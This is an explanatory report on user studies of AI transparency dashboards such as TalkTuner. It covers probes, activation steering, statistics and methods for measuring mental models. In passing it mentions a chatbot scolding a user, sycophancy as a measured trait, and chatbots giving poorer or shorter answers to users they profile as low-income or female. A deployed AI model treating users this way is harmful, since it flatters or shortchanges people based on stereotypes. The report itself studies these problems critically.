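# User studies of whether AI transparency dashboards change people's mental models of AI systems

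## What a transparency dashboard shows and what a mental model is

A transparency dashboard is a display beside an AI system that shows users readings from inside the model while they use it. A reading might be the age a chatbot has inferred for the user, or a score for how strongly it tends towards flattery. An ordinary chat window shows little of this. Designers hope that people who can see these readings will understand the system better and trust it more sensibly, but researchers in human-computer interaction have only recently begun to test this in experiments.

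*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype called TalkTuner. It has a normal chat window on the right and a panel on the left that shows the system's guesses about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status (roughly income, in three bands). All four read "unknown" at the start. After a few messages, the age line might change to "adult", with a bar and a percentage showing the system's confidence. The panel shows only the most likely category unless the user opens a dropdown, where the other options for age are child, adolescent and older adult. Users can also override a guess by pinning a line to, for example, "male", and the system then gives a new answer as though a man had asked.

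The percentages come from the model's activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text. In the Llama 2 chat model behind TalkTuner, each layer represents each small piece of text as 5,120 such numbers. Chen and colleagues had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users whose age, gender and other attributes were known, recorded the activations, and trained linear probes on them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. On conversations held back from the training, the best probes were right 94 to 98% of the time, depending on the attribute. They may well be less accurate for real people than for these simulated users.

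Chen and colleagues point out that language models are unreliable at describing how they arrived at their own output, and that their explanations can be convincing but wrong, so users can't rely on simply asking the chatbot what it has assumed about them. The chatbot's internal estimate of the user also affects its answers. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the team set its internal representation of the user to low socioeconomic status, it replied that there were no direct flights.

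### The proposal of 2023

The idea came from an exchange with ChatGPT that Weaver (2025) recounts in *Inside the Black Box*. The computer scientist Fernanda Viégas, a native Portuguese speaker, asked in Portuguese what to wear to a fancy work event. ChatGPT recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and switched to addressing her as a woman. English rarely requires speakers to mark the gender of the person they are addressing, so an English-speaking user would probably not have noticed the assumption.

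Viégas and her collaborator Martin Wattenberg drew a design argument from the episode in *The System Model and the User Model* (2023). They start from two conjectures: that neural networks contain interpretable models of the parts of the world they deal with, and that these models are natural things to display. They expect two such models to matter in almost every setting. The user model is the AI model's internal representation of the person it is talking to. It can hold plain facts such as age or country, and perhaps judgments too, as when the Bing chatbot told someone in early 2023, "You have not been a good user." The system model is the AI model's internal representation of its own state or character. They would like a display to show, for example, whether the chatbot is currently producing fact or fiction. They add that none of this implies consciousness.

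TalkTuner displays a user model. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration to LLM* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) presents an interface that displays the system model by showing how strongly a chatbot's activations point towards traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. The two kinds of display can lead users to different mistakes, because people can immediately spot a user model that gets their age wrong but have no independent knowledge of how sycophantic a chatbot is.

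The essay's case for dashboards rests mostly on analogy. Cars have gas gauges, ovens have thermometers, and a Tesla's touchscreen shows the road as the car's software has reconstructed it. Neighbouring cars on that screen occasionally flicker or jump between lanes, which the essay counts as a benefit because it reminds the driver that the software is fallible. A later version, *Dashboards for AI* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), adds the example of aviation, where the artificial horizon and the altimeter made aircraft safer and easier to control. Chen and colleagues use early cockpit instruments to make the more modest point that an imprecise gauge can still be worth having.

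Viégas and Wattenberg call their argument "tentative and untested" and say they had run no user studies. They also see ways a display could backfire. For example, a programmer might not enjoy reading the machine's estimate of their skill, even if it is accurate. They think only extensive experimentation can determine which readings help people.

The analogy is also weak because drivers already know what speed is and what to do about too much of it, while hardly anyone understands a chatbot that well. Even trained operators can respond wrongly to an instrument. Gentner (2002), in *Mental Models, Psychology of*, gives the example of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where operators misunderstood what was causing a reading. They saw that the reactor's coolant was at high pressure, took this to mean that there was too much of it, and pumped large amounts away. In fact the level was dangerously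 low, and the pressure was high because the coolant was turning to steam.

### Mental models

In this report, the psychologists' term "mental model" means a person's working beliefs about how a system operates, which they use to predict and explain what it does. The standard description for designers comes from Norman's 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models*. Norman watched experienced users solve arithmetic problems on pocket calculators while thinking aloud. They pressed the CLEAR key repeatedly, even on calculators that did not need clearing. Some called this superstition, but Norman thought it fairly sensible, because a rule that works on every calculator saves people from having to remember what each one needs. He concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, and that people mix up similar devices. The models "need not be technically accurate (and usually are not)",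 as long as they get the person to a workable result.

People can act on a wrong mental model for years. Gentner describes research by Willett Kempton on home heating. Some of the people he interviewed thought the thermostat worked like a valve, so that a higher setting made the furnace work harder. Others thought the furnace ran at a constant rate until the house reached the chosen temperature, which is correct for most household systems. Records from real homes showed behavior consistent with each view. Some families changed the setting twice a day, while others adjusted it constantly and used very high settings, which is expensive and makes sense only if the thermostat works like a valve.

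"Model" has several meanings in this literature. The language model is the AI itself, the user model and the system model are representations inside it, and the mental model is in the user's head. Norman writes t for the system, C(t) for an accurate description of it, M(t) for the user's mental model of it, and C(M(t)) for the researcher's reconstruction of that mental model. In a dashboard study, t is the chatbot, and the probe readings often stand in for C(t). Researchers never observe M(t), so they build C(M(t)) from questionnaire answers. Errors can therefore come from either the probe's readings of the chatbot or the questionnaire's measurement of the user's mental model.

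Mental models also differ in depth. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) separates functional models, where someone knows how to use a thing and what it will do, from structural models, which include how and why it works. Its example of a simple model is a novice's belief that a computer remembers what they type once they press "save". This belief is enough to predict that switching off without saving will lose the work, but it doesn't help when the save fails. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a 1987 report, reserves the term for knowledge of how a system works, which a person can "run" in their head to try out an action before taking it. By that definition, a user who has memorised the commands for printing a file without knowing what they do has no mental model of the system.

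For chatbots, this distinction determines how much researchers can claim for a dashboard. Karny and colleagues argue that people who see only the text form functional models, often based on metaphor or on the assumption that the chatbot has human-like intentions, and that showing them the activations gives them structural information. This is plausible, but users may not use that information to build a structural model. For example, a user might learn from TalkTuner's panel that mentioning grandchildren pushes the age line towards "older adult" and changes the advice. This is useful functional knowledge, but the user may still believe that the chatbot looked up their age in an account record.

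### Four outcomes that studies run together

Studies reporting that a dashboard "improved understanding" can be based on any of several different measures. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), an older experiment with a simpler system, shows how to keep them separate. Its 62 participants used a music recommender over five days. Everyone got a 15-minute tutorial on the controls, and a randomly chosen half got 15 more minutes on how the recommender picked songs. The table lists the study's measures by kind of outcome, and pairs each kind with the question it would help answer about a chatbot with an age panel.

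| Outcome | Question about the age panel | Measure in the music study |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Do people trust or like the chatbot more? | Ratings of satisfaction and a standard kit for recording users' reactions |
| Self-rated understanding | Do people feel that they know how it works? | A 7-point rating of confidence in understanding the recommender |
| Measured understanding | Can people correctly say what it will do, or why? | Six multiple-choice questions about which action would achieve a stated goal |
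| Behaviour | Do people use it differently? | Logs of which controls people used, how often and for how long |

A person's attitude towards a system, their self-rated understanding of it and their actual understanding can change independently. An attitude is how a person feels about a system, such as trust, comfort or willingness to use it, and someone can like a system they have entirely misunderstood. Self-rated understanding is the easiest to mistake for actual understanding. In their 2013 paper, Kulesza and colleagues cite a study by Cramer and others in which explanations of why a system considered two items similar helped participants believe that they understood it, but the study didn't measure whether they did. Karny and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring trust and self-rated predictive ability separately from their main outcome, calibration error, which is the distance between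 a participant's ratings of the chatbot's traits and the scores computed from its activations.

Understanding a system better does not automatically change how people use it. In the music study, the participants whose mental models improved most were also more likely to get the recommender working to their satisfaction. But the researchers could randomise only the tutorial, not how much each participant's mental model improved, so keen participants may have done better at both.

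A mental model can change without becoming more accurate. To account for this, Kulesza and colleagues added points for right answers and subtracted them for wrong ones, with more at stake the more confident the participant was, so totals ran from −24 to +24. They subtracted the first day's total from the fifth day's to get a change score, and a negative score suggested that a participant had replaced sound beliefs with unsound ones. A survey that asks only "Did the dashboard change how you think about the chatbot?" would count that person as a success. Researchers need a right answer to compare a mental model with before they can say it improved, and for a chatbot's inner workings that answer is itself an estimate.

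A user's mental model may well stay the same. The 2013 paper describes research by Tullio and others on a system that predicted whether office workers were available. When users saw evidence that contradicted their idea of how the system worked, they often tried to fit the evidence into that idea.

### p-values, Cohen's d and confidence intervals

Nearly every study of this kind reports a p-value, which is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment did nothing. In the music study, the group with the longer tutorial scored higher on the comprehension questions on the first day, with p = .004. If the extra tutorial had no effect on comprehension, a gap at least that big would appear in about 4 out of 1,000 such studies. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below .05, and Karny and colleagues use the same threshold.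 A p-value is not the probability that the treatment is useless, and it does not measure the size of the effect, because with enough participants even a trivial difference will produce a tiny p.

Cohen's d measures the size of an effect. It is the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their mean. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a 5-point difference between groups is a d of 0.5. This makes it possible to compare studies that used different scales. Karny and colleagues report d = −0.36 for the effect of their displays on calibration error. The minus sign means that error was lower with the displays. The groups differed by only about a third of a standard deviation, so many people without a display still had lower calibration error than many people with one.

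A confidence interval gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. In the same study, three people rated 60 of the instructions that the team had generated to make a chatbot show a trait at a set strength from 1 to 10. Their ratings differed from the intended strength by 0.99 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.21. The ratings are therefore reasonably compatible with a true average error of 0.8, but not with one of 2. Over many repeated studies, about 95% of intervals computed this way would contain the true value. When the interval is for a difference between two groups, both its width and whether it includes zero matter. Suppose a small dashboard study finds d = 0.4 with an interval from −0.1 to 0.9. Those data are compatible with the dashboard having no effect and with it having a large one.

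## The TalkTuner study of 2024 and the claim it made

In 2024 Chen and colleagues gave the TalkTuner dashboard to 19 people and concluded that such a tool "can have a significant effect on people's attitudes, changing their own mental models". The study collected much firmer evidence for an effect on people's feelings than for a change in their beliefs.

### From activations to a percentage

TalkTuner ran on LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chatbot with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that Meta had released for anyone to download. Two formulas express the linear probe's weighted sum, s, and the probability, p, that appears on the panel as a percentage:

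s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The x values are the activations at one layer, the w values are the probe's weights, and b is a constant. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives about 0.88, and a score of 4 gives about 0.98, so the bar fills more slowly as the score rises above 0. TalkTuner repeated the calculation after every turn of the conversation.

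The percentage is the probe's confidence, not the chatbot's. If the panel shows "male, 85%" to a woman, the chatbot may have represented her as a man, or it may have represented her correctly and the probe's reading was wrong. She can't tell which, and neither can a researcher who checks the panel against her actual gender.

The panel can also show only the categories its designers trained probes for. Chen and colleagues at first generated conversations with non-binary users too, but removed the category because the data and the resulting probes had numerous problems, such as conflating non-binary identity with sexual orientation. A non-binary user of TalkTuner would therefore see a percentage for "male" or "female", with no sign that the designers had considered a third category.

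When a user pins an attribute, TalkTuner adds a multiple of a probe's weights to the chatbot's activations while it composes the answer:

x′ = x + N·w

N sets the strength of the push. When the team tested this on requests for New York apartments and for cars, the chatbot's suggestions became more expensive the harder they pushed the activations towards "upper class". The probes that read an attribute most accurately were not the most effective at steering it, so the team trained a second set of probes for the controls. The gender bar and the button that pins "female" therefore use two different directions in the activations. This is easy to miss from the screen, where a user would naturally assume that the button moves whatever the bar measures.

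A probe might also react to vocabulary alone. The message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" produces a reading of "wealthy", which could reflect the chatbot's picture of the user or just the expensive brand name. In *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) describe a test in which they put car brands from Kia to Rolls-Royce into two sentences each, one in which the user has the car and one in which George told the user that a friend has it. A probe that reacted only to the brand would give both sentences the same reading, while one that tracked the user should respond much more to the user's own car. They took the result as support for a real user model. The other half of their argument was the Hawaii experiment, in which changing the representation changed what the chatbot said about direct flights.

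These checks don't address stereotypes in the training conversations. A language model playing an older adult may well mention grandchildren and transistor radios more often than older adults do, and a probe trained on its output will learn those cues. Weaver describes a 2025 Harvard workshop where Viégas and Wattenberg showed the prototype. Some attendees observed that certain probes reflect stereotypes more than insight, and one proposal from the workshop was to use real conversations in future studies.

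### Nineteen people and three interfaces

Sixteen of the 19 participants were students or researchers. Each worked through three tasks with three interfaces: an ordinary chat window, the chat with the panel's readings, and the chat with both readings and controls. They thought aloud as they worked. They filled in a questionnaire after the first interface and another after the third, and then took part in an interview.

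Three of the paper's authors coded what participants said. Coding means labeling every passage that makes a particular point, so that researchers can count how many people made it. Chen and colleagues arrived at 28 codes, including one for people who were unsure that user models exist.

Participants did not fill out a questionnaire after using the interface that had readings but no controls. The ratings therefore compare an ordinary chatbot with a dashboard that people could both read and operate, and if participants preferred the dashboard, they may simply have liked being able to correct it. This is a serious gap for studying the effect of seeing the readings, and another questionnaire would have added only a few minutes per participant. The plain chatbot also seems to have come first for everyone, since its questionnaire followed the first interface and the dashboard's followed the third,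 so practice or fatigue could explain some of the difference in ratings.

These choices make more sense if the study was a design probe, in which researchers give a few people a working prototype to provoke reactions and ideas. Participants did offer many design suggestions. But in a short public summary of the work, Chen and colleagues wrote that they expected users to benefit from seeing and controlling the chatbot's user model, and that they built and evaluated TalkTuner to test this. A design probe can't settle whether users benefit, and most of the difficulty in interpreting the study comes from its having both purposes.

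### How well the panel read real people

After six turns of conversation, the panel was right about participants' age, gender and education 78% of the time on average, compared with 94 to 98% for the same kind of probe on simulated conversations. The 78% excludes socioeconomic status, the attribute behind several of the team's most striking examples.

The 78% average is hard to judge because the participants were probably not very varied. Suppose that all 19 were adults and that only the 16 students and researchers belonged in the highest education category. A panel that always showed "adult" and the highest education level, and picked a gender at random, would be right about age for 100% of them, education for 84% and gender for about 50%, which also averages about 78%. The real panel's accuracy did rise as the conversations went on, so the probes were presumably picking up information from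 what people wrote. Even so, showing that a panel can infer users' attributes requires participants who differ in those attributes.

Over all turns, including the early ones, the panel was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. With so few people of each gender, chance could explain part of the gap. The gap still affects how to read the other results, because the women saw a less accurate dashboard on average. If men and women had rated the chatbot differently, nobody could have told whether the cause was taste or the quality of the probes.

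Participants enjoyed testing the system and found examples of bias that nobody had planted. One asked for a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives, and the chatbot shortened it to eight days when the socioeconomic setting was low. Without the dashboard, a user would probably have attributed the missing days to carelessness. Participants also noticed that the chatbot gave shorter and less detailed answers when it took the user to be a woman.

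The Maldives trip is memorable, but a single example is a poor measurement. Chatbots often answer the same request differently each time, so a fair test would generate the itinerary many times at each setting and compare the average lengths. The controls also push the activations by an amount the designers chose, which may be further than an ordinary conversation with a poorer customer would ever move them. Still, the shorter trip fits the team's tests with apartments and cars, where the suggestions changed steadily with the strength of the push. A participant could reasonably conclude that this chatbot sometimes offers people less when its user model puts them in a lower income band. Pressing the button could not show participants how often this happens to real people with low incomes.

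### The evidence on attitudes

The table sorts the main results by the kinds of outcome that the music recommender study kept apart.

| Result | Source of evidence | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants were more willing to use the dashboard than the plain chatbot (p below .05) | Item on both questionnaires | Attitude |
| Eleven people enjoyed the dashboard and wanted to use it in future | Participants' comments | Attitude |
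| Seven worried about privacy and five felt uncomfortable | Participants' comments | Attitude |
| Ten tied their trust to the accuracy of the user model | Participants' comments | Attitude, with a belief behind it |
| Seven said the chatbot had become more transparent | Participants' comments | Self-rated understanding |
| Eight expressed surprise at the user model | Interview | A belief that had probably changed |
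| Six likened the chatbot to a human | Interview | A belief of uncertain accuracy |

The table has no entry for measured understanding because the study did not test participants' knowledge of how the chatbot worked.

Participants rated the dashboard highly, with averages of 6.11 and 6.00 out of 7 on two items. Only two questions, one about future use and one about trust, appeared on both questionnaires, so the other ratings cannot be compared with ratings of the plain chatbot. The dashboard scored higher on future use (p < .05), which gives the claim about attitudes some statistical support. However, the participants were mostly students and researchers trying something new while other researchers listened, and they may have been more curious about the inside of a chatbot than most people are.

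Participants could like the dashboard and still feel uneasy about it. One found it uncomfortable to think "that AI is analyzing who I am behind the screen". Another would "rather see it and be able to adjust it" than have the chatbot keep a hidden user model. A third suspected that the chatbot might come to hold far more information about people than the panel displayed, and pointed out that without a dashboard they would have no way to tell. A single rating of comfort would not separate these reactions, since someone can be unhappy that the chatbot profiles them and grateful for the panel that revealed it. The controls also caused some unease. One participant remarked that a person of low socioeconomic status might not enjoy having to set their status to "low" by hand.

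Trust both rose and fell. Ten people connected their trust to the accuracy of the user model, and finding stereotyped answers often undermined it. In a talk in October 2024, Viégas and Wattenberg presented only the fall. Their slide on the user study describes people as becoming "wiser and more distrustful" and lists increased distrust among the lessons. The slide gives no evidence that people became wiser except that they became more distrustful. Losing trust seems wise after catching the chatbot shortening a holiday, but people can also lose trust in a system for bad reasons.

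The link between trust in the chatbot and the accuracy of its user model also deserves suspicion. A chatbot can guess a user's age correctly and still invent a hotel, or guess it wrongly and still give excellent advice on what to wear to a party. The accuracy of the user model matters when the answer depends on who is asking, as with an exercise plan for an older adult, but otherwise it's a poor guide to the quality of the answer. If the panel led people to treat a good guess about themselves as a sign of good advice in general, some of them left the study with a worse mental model than they had before, and measuring trust alone would not reveal this.

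### The evidence on mental models

The two repeated questions measured willingness to use a chatbot and trust in it. Both are attitudes, so the answers can't show that anyone's mental model changed. The paper's evidence for that change comes from what people said in interviews. Interviews are a good way to learn about beliefs, and they often reveal things a researcher would not have thought to put in a questionnaire, but they are much weaker evidence of whether beliefs changed, by how much, and in how many people.

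The best evidence that the dashboard changed participants' mental models is that eight of them said they were surprised by the existence and accuracy of the user model. People are surprised when they had expected something else, so some of these eight very likely came away with a new belief, that a chatbot models the person it is talking to. That belief is worth having, and it is true of at least this chatbot.

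It is impossible to say exactly how many participants came to believe that chatbots profile their users. Eight of 19 said they were surprised, but some of them may have always assumed that chatbots do this and been surprised only by how well this one did it. Of the other eleven, some may have known about user models already, some may have been surprised without mentioning it, and some may have remained unconvinced. People in an interview mention what comes to mind, so eight is the minimum number who were surprised and should not be treated as a rate of 42%. Asking everyone the same question before and after they saw the panel would have separated these groups.

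Some participants were unconvinced or at least unsure, since the researchers had a code for people who doubted that user models exist. Their doubt was reasonable. A panel that shows "adult" to an adult is weak evidence, because a designer could produce the same display with a few rules about vocabulary and no access to the activations. The controls offer better evidence, because a user who pins a different gender and gets different clothing recommendations can at least see that the setting affects the answer. But the user might still suspect that the button secretly adds "the user is a man" to the message. Ruling this out requires knowing how the system was built, and participants had to trust the researchers about that.

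The six people who likened the chatbot to a human are harder to classify. The comparison is partly apt, because people also size each other up and adjust what they say, often without noticing. Wattenberg made the same comparison to Weaver, saying that nobody expects another person to arrive as a blank slate and that people should treat AI the same way, as "something that has a point of view". The comparison works quite well as a functional model, because it correctly predicts that a chatbot will form assumptions from small hints and tailor its answers accordingly.

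The human comparison can mislead as an account of how the system works. A person who has formed an impression of someone usually remembers them a week later and may be offended if contradicted, but LLaMa2Chat does neither. Karny and colleagues associate such metaphors with seeing only the text, yet about a third of the people in the TalkTuner study made the human comparison with the display in front of them. Perhaps they already thought of chatbots that way, or perhaps a panel headed by guesses about the user's age and gender suggests a mind that is doing the guessing. The interviews can't show which explanation is right, and the difference is rather important for a designer.

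The evidence better supports the view that people learned how to get a different answer. They changed a setting, regenerated the reply and saw what happened, which is how some of them found the shorter trip and the less detailed answers to women. The calculator users in Norman's study had the same kind of functional knowledge, which people can gain without knowing what an activation is. The study did not test whether participants could predict the effect of a setting they hadn't tried.

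Seven participants said the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent, and one added that it showed how the user model might affect the responses. They were judging their own understanding, and they might be right. Their answers would be stronger evidence of understanding if they had then explained accurately where the panel's percentages came from.

The interviews make it likely that some people's beliefs changed, but the paper's wording is somewhat stronger than that. "Significant" has a technical meaning in a paper that reports p-values, and the phrase about mental models is grammatically tied to the "significant effect on people's attitudes". A quick reader will therefore take both as statistical findings, although only the effect on attitudes was tested statistically. The evidence supports saying that participants were more willing to use the dashboard than the plain chatbot, and that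 several described learning something new about how chatbots treat their users.

### How the claim travelled

The paper's abstract is more careful than its conclusion. In the abstract, Chen and colleagues report that users appreciated seeing internal states, which helped them expose biased behaviour and increased their sense of control, but they don't mention mental models. Viégas repeated the conclusion's stronger wording almost unchanged in *AI Dashboard Design*, an invited talk at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024. She did call the work "an initial user study" and its findings suggestive, but listeners would have had to read the paper to learn what had been measured.

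Other accounts went further beyond the study's data. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *How Do AI Chatbots See Us?* (2025), an announcement of a talk at Harvard that March, Viégas and Wattenberg argue that a display like theirs lets people use AI "more effectively, safely, and enjoyably". The TalkTuner study provides evidence for "enjoyably", but it did not measure harm or how well people completed their tasks with and without the panel. The announcement presents the claim as the speakers' argument and doesn't cite the study for it, but an audience that then hears about a user study is likely to connect the two.

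Viégas and Wattenberg were much more cautious in their April 2025 essay, which is the better guide to what they could support. They cited the TalkTuner paper only as a sign that finding and using such features may be feasible, and did not mention that they had already reported an effect on mental models. They called the question of which internal states will help users, and under what circumstances, "wide open".

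The dashboard reached a wider public in May 2025, when Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, wrote about it in *The Atlantic*. In Slashdot's *People Should Know About the 'Beliefs' LLMs Form About Them While Conversing*, he summarised the article as partly about "how weird it is to see the dials turn" during a conversation, which is another first-hand report of surprise, from an unusually well-informed user. His interest was mainly in policy. He imagined a car dealership's chatbot that works out over a friendly chat how much a buyer is ready to spend, and he suggested that people could demand to see and correct what a model assumes about them. In the passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What AI Thinks It Knows About You* (2025), he wrote that users can insist that a model "believe" something different only "to the extent that its generalizations and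 stereotyping can be accurately measured". The dashboard was right about women 58.6% of the time, so it is some way from meeting that condition.

Weaver's article of December 2025 gets some details of the study wrong. It describes the participants as "19 students", although only 16 were students or researchers. It also includes race among the attributes on the panel, although TalkTuner has no reading for it, and a short notice that the Berkman Klein Center published to promote the article repeats this error. These are small mistakes, though the one about race could matter to a reader deciding how intrusive such a panel would be.

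Weaver also writes, mistakenly, that the chatbot became more accurate "as the bot engaged with more users". In the study, accuracy rose over the turns of a single conversation, as each person gave the chatbot more information. The chatbot carried nothing over from one participant to the next. On the paper's page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers, a reader asked how a finished, read-only model that millions of people use could store anything about a particular user. Chen and colleagues replied that the information comes from the conversation itself. The model processes the text and represents the user in its activations for that chat, so the same model holds different representations in different chats. The reader correctly understood that the model doesn't change from user to user, but wrongly concluded that it could have no user model. Weaver accepted that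 the chatbot had a user model but mistook its source. A questionnaire on trust and future use would not have detected either misunderstanding.

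## Choosing how to measure a mental model

To detect a misunderstanding like Weaver's, researchers have to set a task that someone who holds it will get wrong. A multiple-choice question about where the chatbot gets its information about the user would work, and asking people to explain the panel to a friend might. Researchers have used many such tasks to study mental models of AI. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 of these studies and found that the choice of method depended more on the type of system and the customs of each research community than on any theory of mental models.

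They also found that the studies have two goals. Some evaluate how well people understand a particular system, while others look for the theories that ordinary people hold about AI in general. A dashboard study usually has the narrower goal, so its questions need to be about the system the dashboard describes. Someone could correctly answer "Do chatbots make assumptions about their users?" after reading a newspaper article, without having learned anything from the dashboard.

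The workshop proposal *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026) warns that results from different methods are hard to compare because each method assumes something different about what a mental model is. A drawing task, for example, suits people who picture something like a diagram, while a prediction test only requires them to anticipate the output. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), a widely cited guide, provides ready-made scales for several attitudes. But for mental models, it lists several methods with their strengths and weaknesses and leaves the choice to the researcher.

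### Attitude scales

Participants rate statements such as "I trust this chatbot", usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, and researchers average the ratings. TalkTuner's questionnaire on trust and future use used this kind of scale. In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), an earlier version of the guide, Hoffman and colleagues say that a measure of trust should ask at least whether people trust the machine's outputs and whether they would follow its advice. The guide recommends asking several times during a session, because trust can collapse quickly after a conspicuous error and a single rating at the end would miss that.

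Attitude scales measure feelings quickly and inexpensively, but a higher trust score isn't necessarily better. Ideally, people trust a system only for the tasks it does well. A dashboard that shows users when a chatbot is guessing should lower their trust in those answers. Their average trust could stay the same while they became much better at telling which answers to rely on.

Satisfaction scales are easy to mistake for tests of understanding. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction with an explanation as the degree to which people feel that they understand the system, and their scale asks about this feeling and about the explanation's completeness, detail and usefulness. To check that the scale separates good explanations from bad ones, they had eight volunteers rate explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00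 (d = 1.5), although with so few raters the p-value was only below .08. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details as well as errors, so volunteers could have rated them lower without noticing the errors, and a polished but false explanation might have scored well.

### Self-rated understanding and the illusion of explanatory depth

Researchers can also ask people directly how well they understand a system. This takes a few seconds and captures the feeling of knowing, but people often overestimate how much they understand.

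Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood things such as crossbows and tides, then had them write out an explanation or apply what they knew. Afterwards, people lowered their ratings. Their initial overconfidence is called the illusion of explanatory depth. It is stronger for knowledge of causes than for facts such as the names of capitals, procedures such as baking, or the plots of films. One likely reason is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they know how the parts work together. Another is that they don't have a clear idea of what a complete explanation would contain, so they don't notice what theirs lacks.

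A dashboard could easily produce this illusion. It gives users names for parts of the model, such as "socioeconomic status" or "sycophancy", and puts a number beside each. After a few minutes a user can name every reading on the panel and may well feel that they understand the chatbot.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether explanations of an AI system have this effect. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website, where an AI system predicted the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. A spreadsheet showed 16 loan requests at a time, with red shading for characteristics that had raised a borrower's predicted risk and blue for those that had lowered it. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one borrower's risk by 7 percentage points from the average of 32%. These numbers were Shapley values, which come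 from game theory and divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the borrower's characteristics. The lenders had the same task as dashboard users, who have to work out how a system behaves in general from readings about single cases, although Shapley values don't come from activations.

Forty people took part with a moderator on a video call, and 107 took part online without one. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages. Chromik and colleagues explained what the numbers meant. At level 4, for instance, people think they know which characteristics matter more than others. The table gives the average ratings.

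| Stage | With a moderator (40) | Online (107) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not included | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the system works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Participants felt they understood the system better once they had the explanations, and a study that used only the measures in the first two rows would have reported a significant improvement in understanding. On the test, however, participants got only 2.85 of 8 questions right with a moderator and 2.66 online. Guessing would have given 1.86. They had learned something, but much less than a rating of 4.75 suggests. Because nobody took the test before seeing the explanations, it is unclear how much of the small advantage over guessing came from the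 explanations.

Writing an explanation significantly lowered participants' self-ratings only when a moderator was present. Online participants wrote for an average of 6.7 minutes, compared with 10.9 for moderated participants, and had also spent less time exploring. Taking the test didn't lower self-ratings in either group, and online participants lowered theirs only after seeing their scores. Researchers who recruit online therefore can't rely on a written explanation, or a test whose scores participants don't see, to lower inflated self-ratings.

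Some of the final drop in ratings may be due to disappointment, since people who have just learned they scored three out of eight might rate themselves lower than they should. The study had no group that re-rated itself without seeing results. But participants saw the correct answers along with their marks, so if anything they knew slightly more than before, and their earlier ratings were probably too high.

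In the conference poster *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, Aslanov (2025) concludes that interacting with ChatGPT magnifies the illusion, defined as the gap between how people rate their skill at explaining something and how they later rate the explanation they produced. Measuring this gap doesn't require an answer key, but it can't show which of the two self-ratings was closer to the truth.

### Interviews and thinking aloud

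Researchers ask people how they think a system works, or have them talk through their reasoning while they use it. The researchers then code the transcripts, as Chen and colleagues did for TalkTuner. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), researchers have usually studied mental models of computer systems by interviewing people or asking them questions while they do something else.

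Open-ended methods let people express beliefs that researchers didn't think to ask about. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy found that studies of AI have gone beyond functional and structural mental models to include analogies and human-like pictures of the system. A multiple-choice test is likely to miss these, including the comparison to a person that six TalkTuner participants made.

Interview results depend heavily on the interviewer's skill, and a question such as "Did you realise that the chatbot was profiling you?" suggests the belief it is meant to detect. People also defend their ideas with what Hoffman and colleagues call "knowledge shields", arguments that let learners keep an oversimplified picture when something contradicts it. Thinking aloud takes up attention that people need for the task, so Chromik and colleagues asked only 6 of their 40 moderated participants to do it.

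Interviews are slow to analyse, but not everyone in a study needs one. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that a reasonably representative group of 10 to 12 participants is enough for the more demanding methods. A dashboard study could interview a dozen people first, then use their misunderstandings as the wrong options in a multiple-choice test for everyone else.

### Drawing or explaining the system

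In a drawing task, participants make a diagram of how the system works. In a teach-back task, they explain it as if to someone else. Researchers can score the diagram or explanation by breaking it into simple statements and comparing these with an expert's. Hoffman and colleagues, for example, divide an explanation of cruise control into ten concepts, seven relations and six statements, one of which is that the control unit calculates the car's speed. The score is the percentage of the expert's elements that appear in the participant's version.

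For TalkTuner, the expert's list might have four statements: the model turns the conversation into activations, a probe multiplies them by weights, the sum becomes a percentage, and the panel shows the most likely category. A participant who mentions only the last two scores 50%. Someone who mentions the same two but also says, falsely, that the chatbot looked up their age in an account record gets the same score. This score measures completeness, so researchers need to count false statements separately.

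Because these tasks require more than recognition, doing well on them is good evidence that someone has a structural model. But they also favor people who write or draw fluently. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) mentions work that used the length of people's explanations as one of its measures, and a talkative participant with a poor mental model would score well on that measure.

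Explaining something also helps people understand it, as Hoffman and colleagues note. If participants explain the dashboard before taking a knowledge test, their scores reflect the effects of both the dashboard and the explaining. The simplest remedy is to put the explanation task last.

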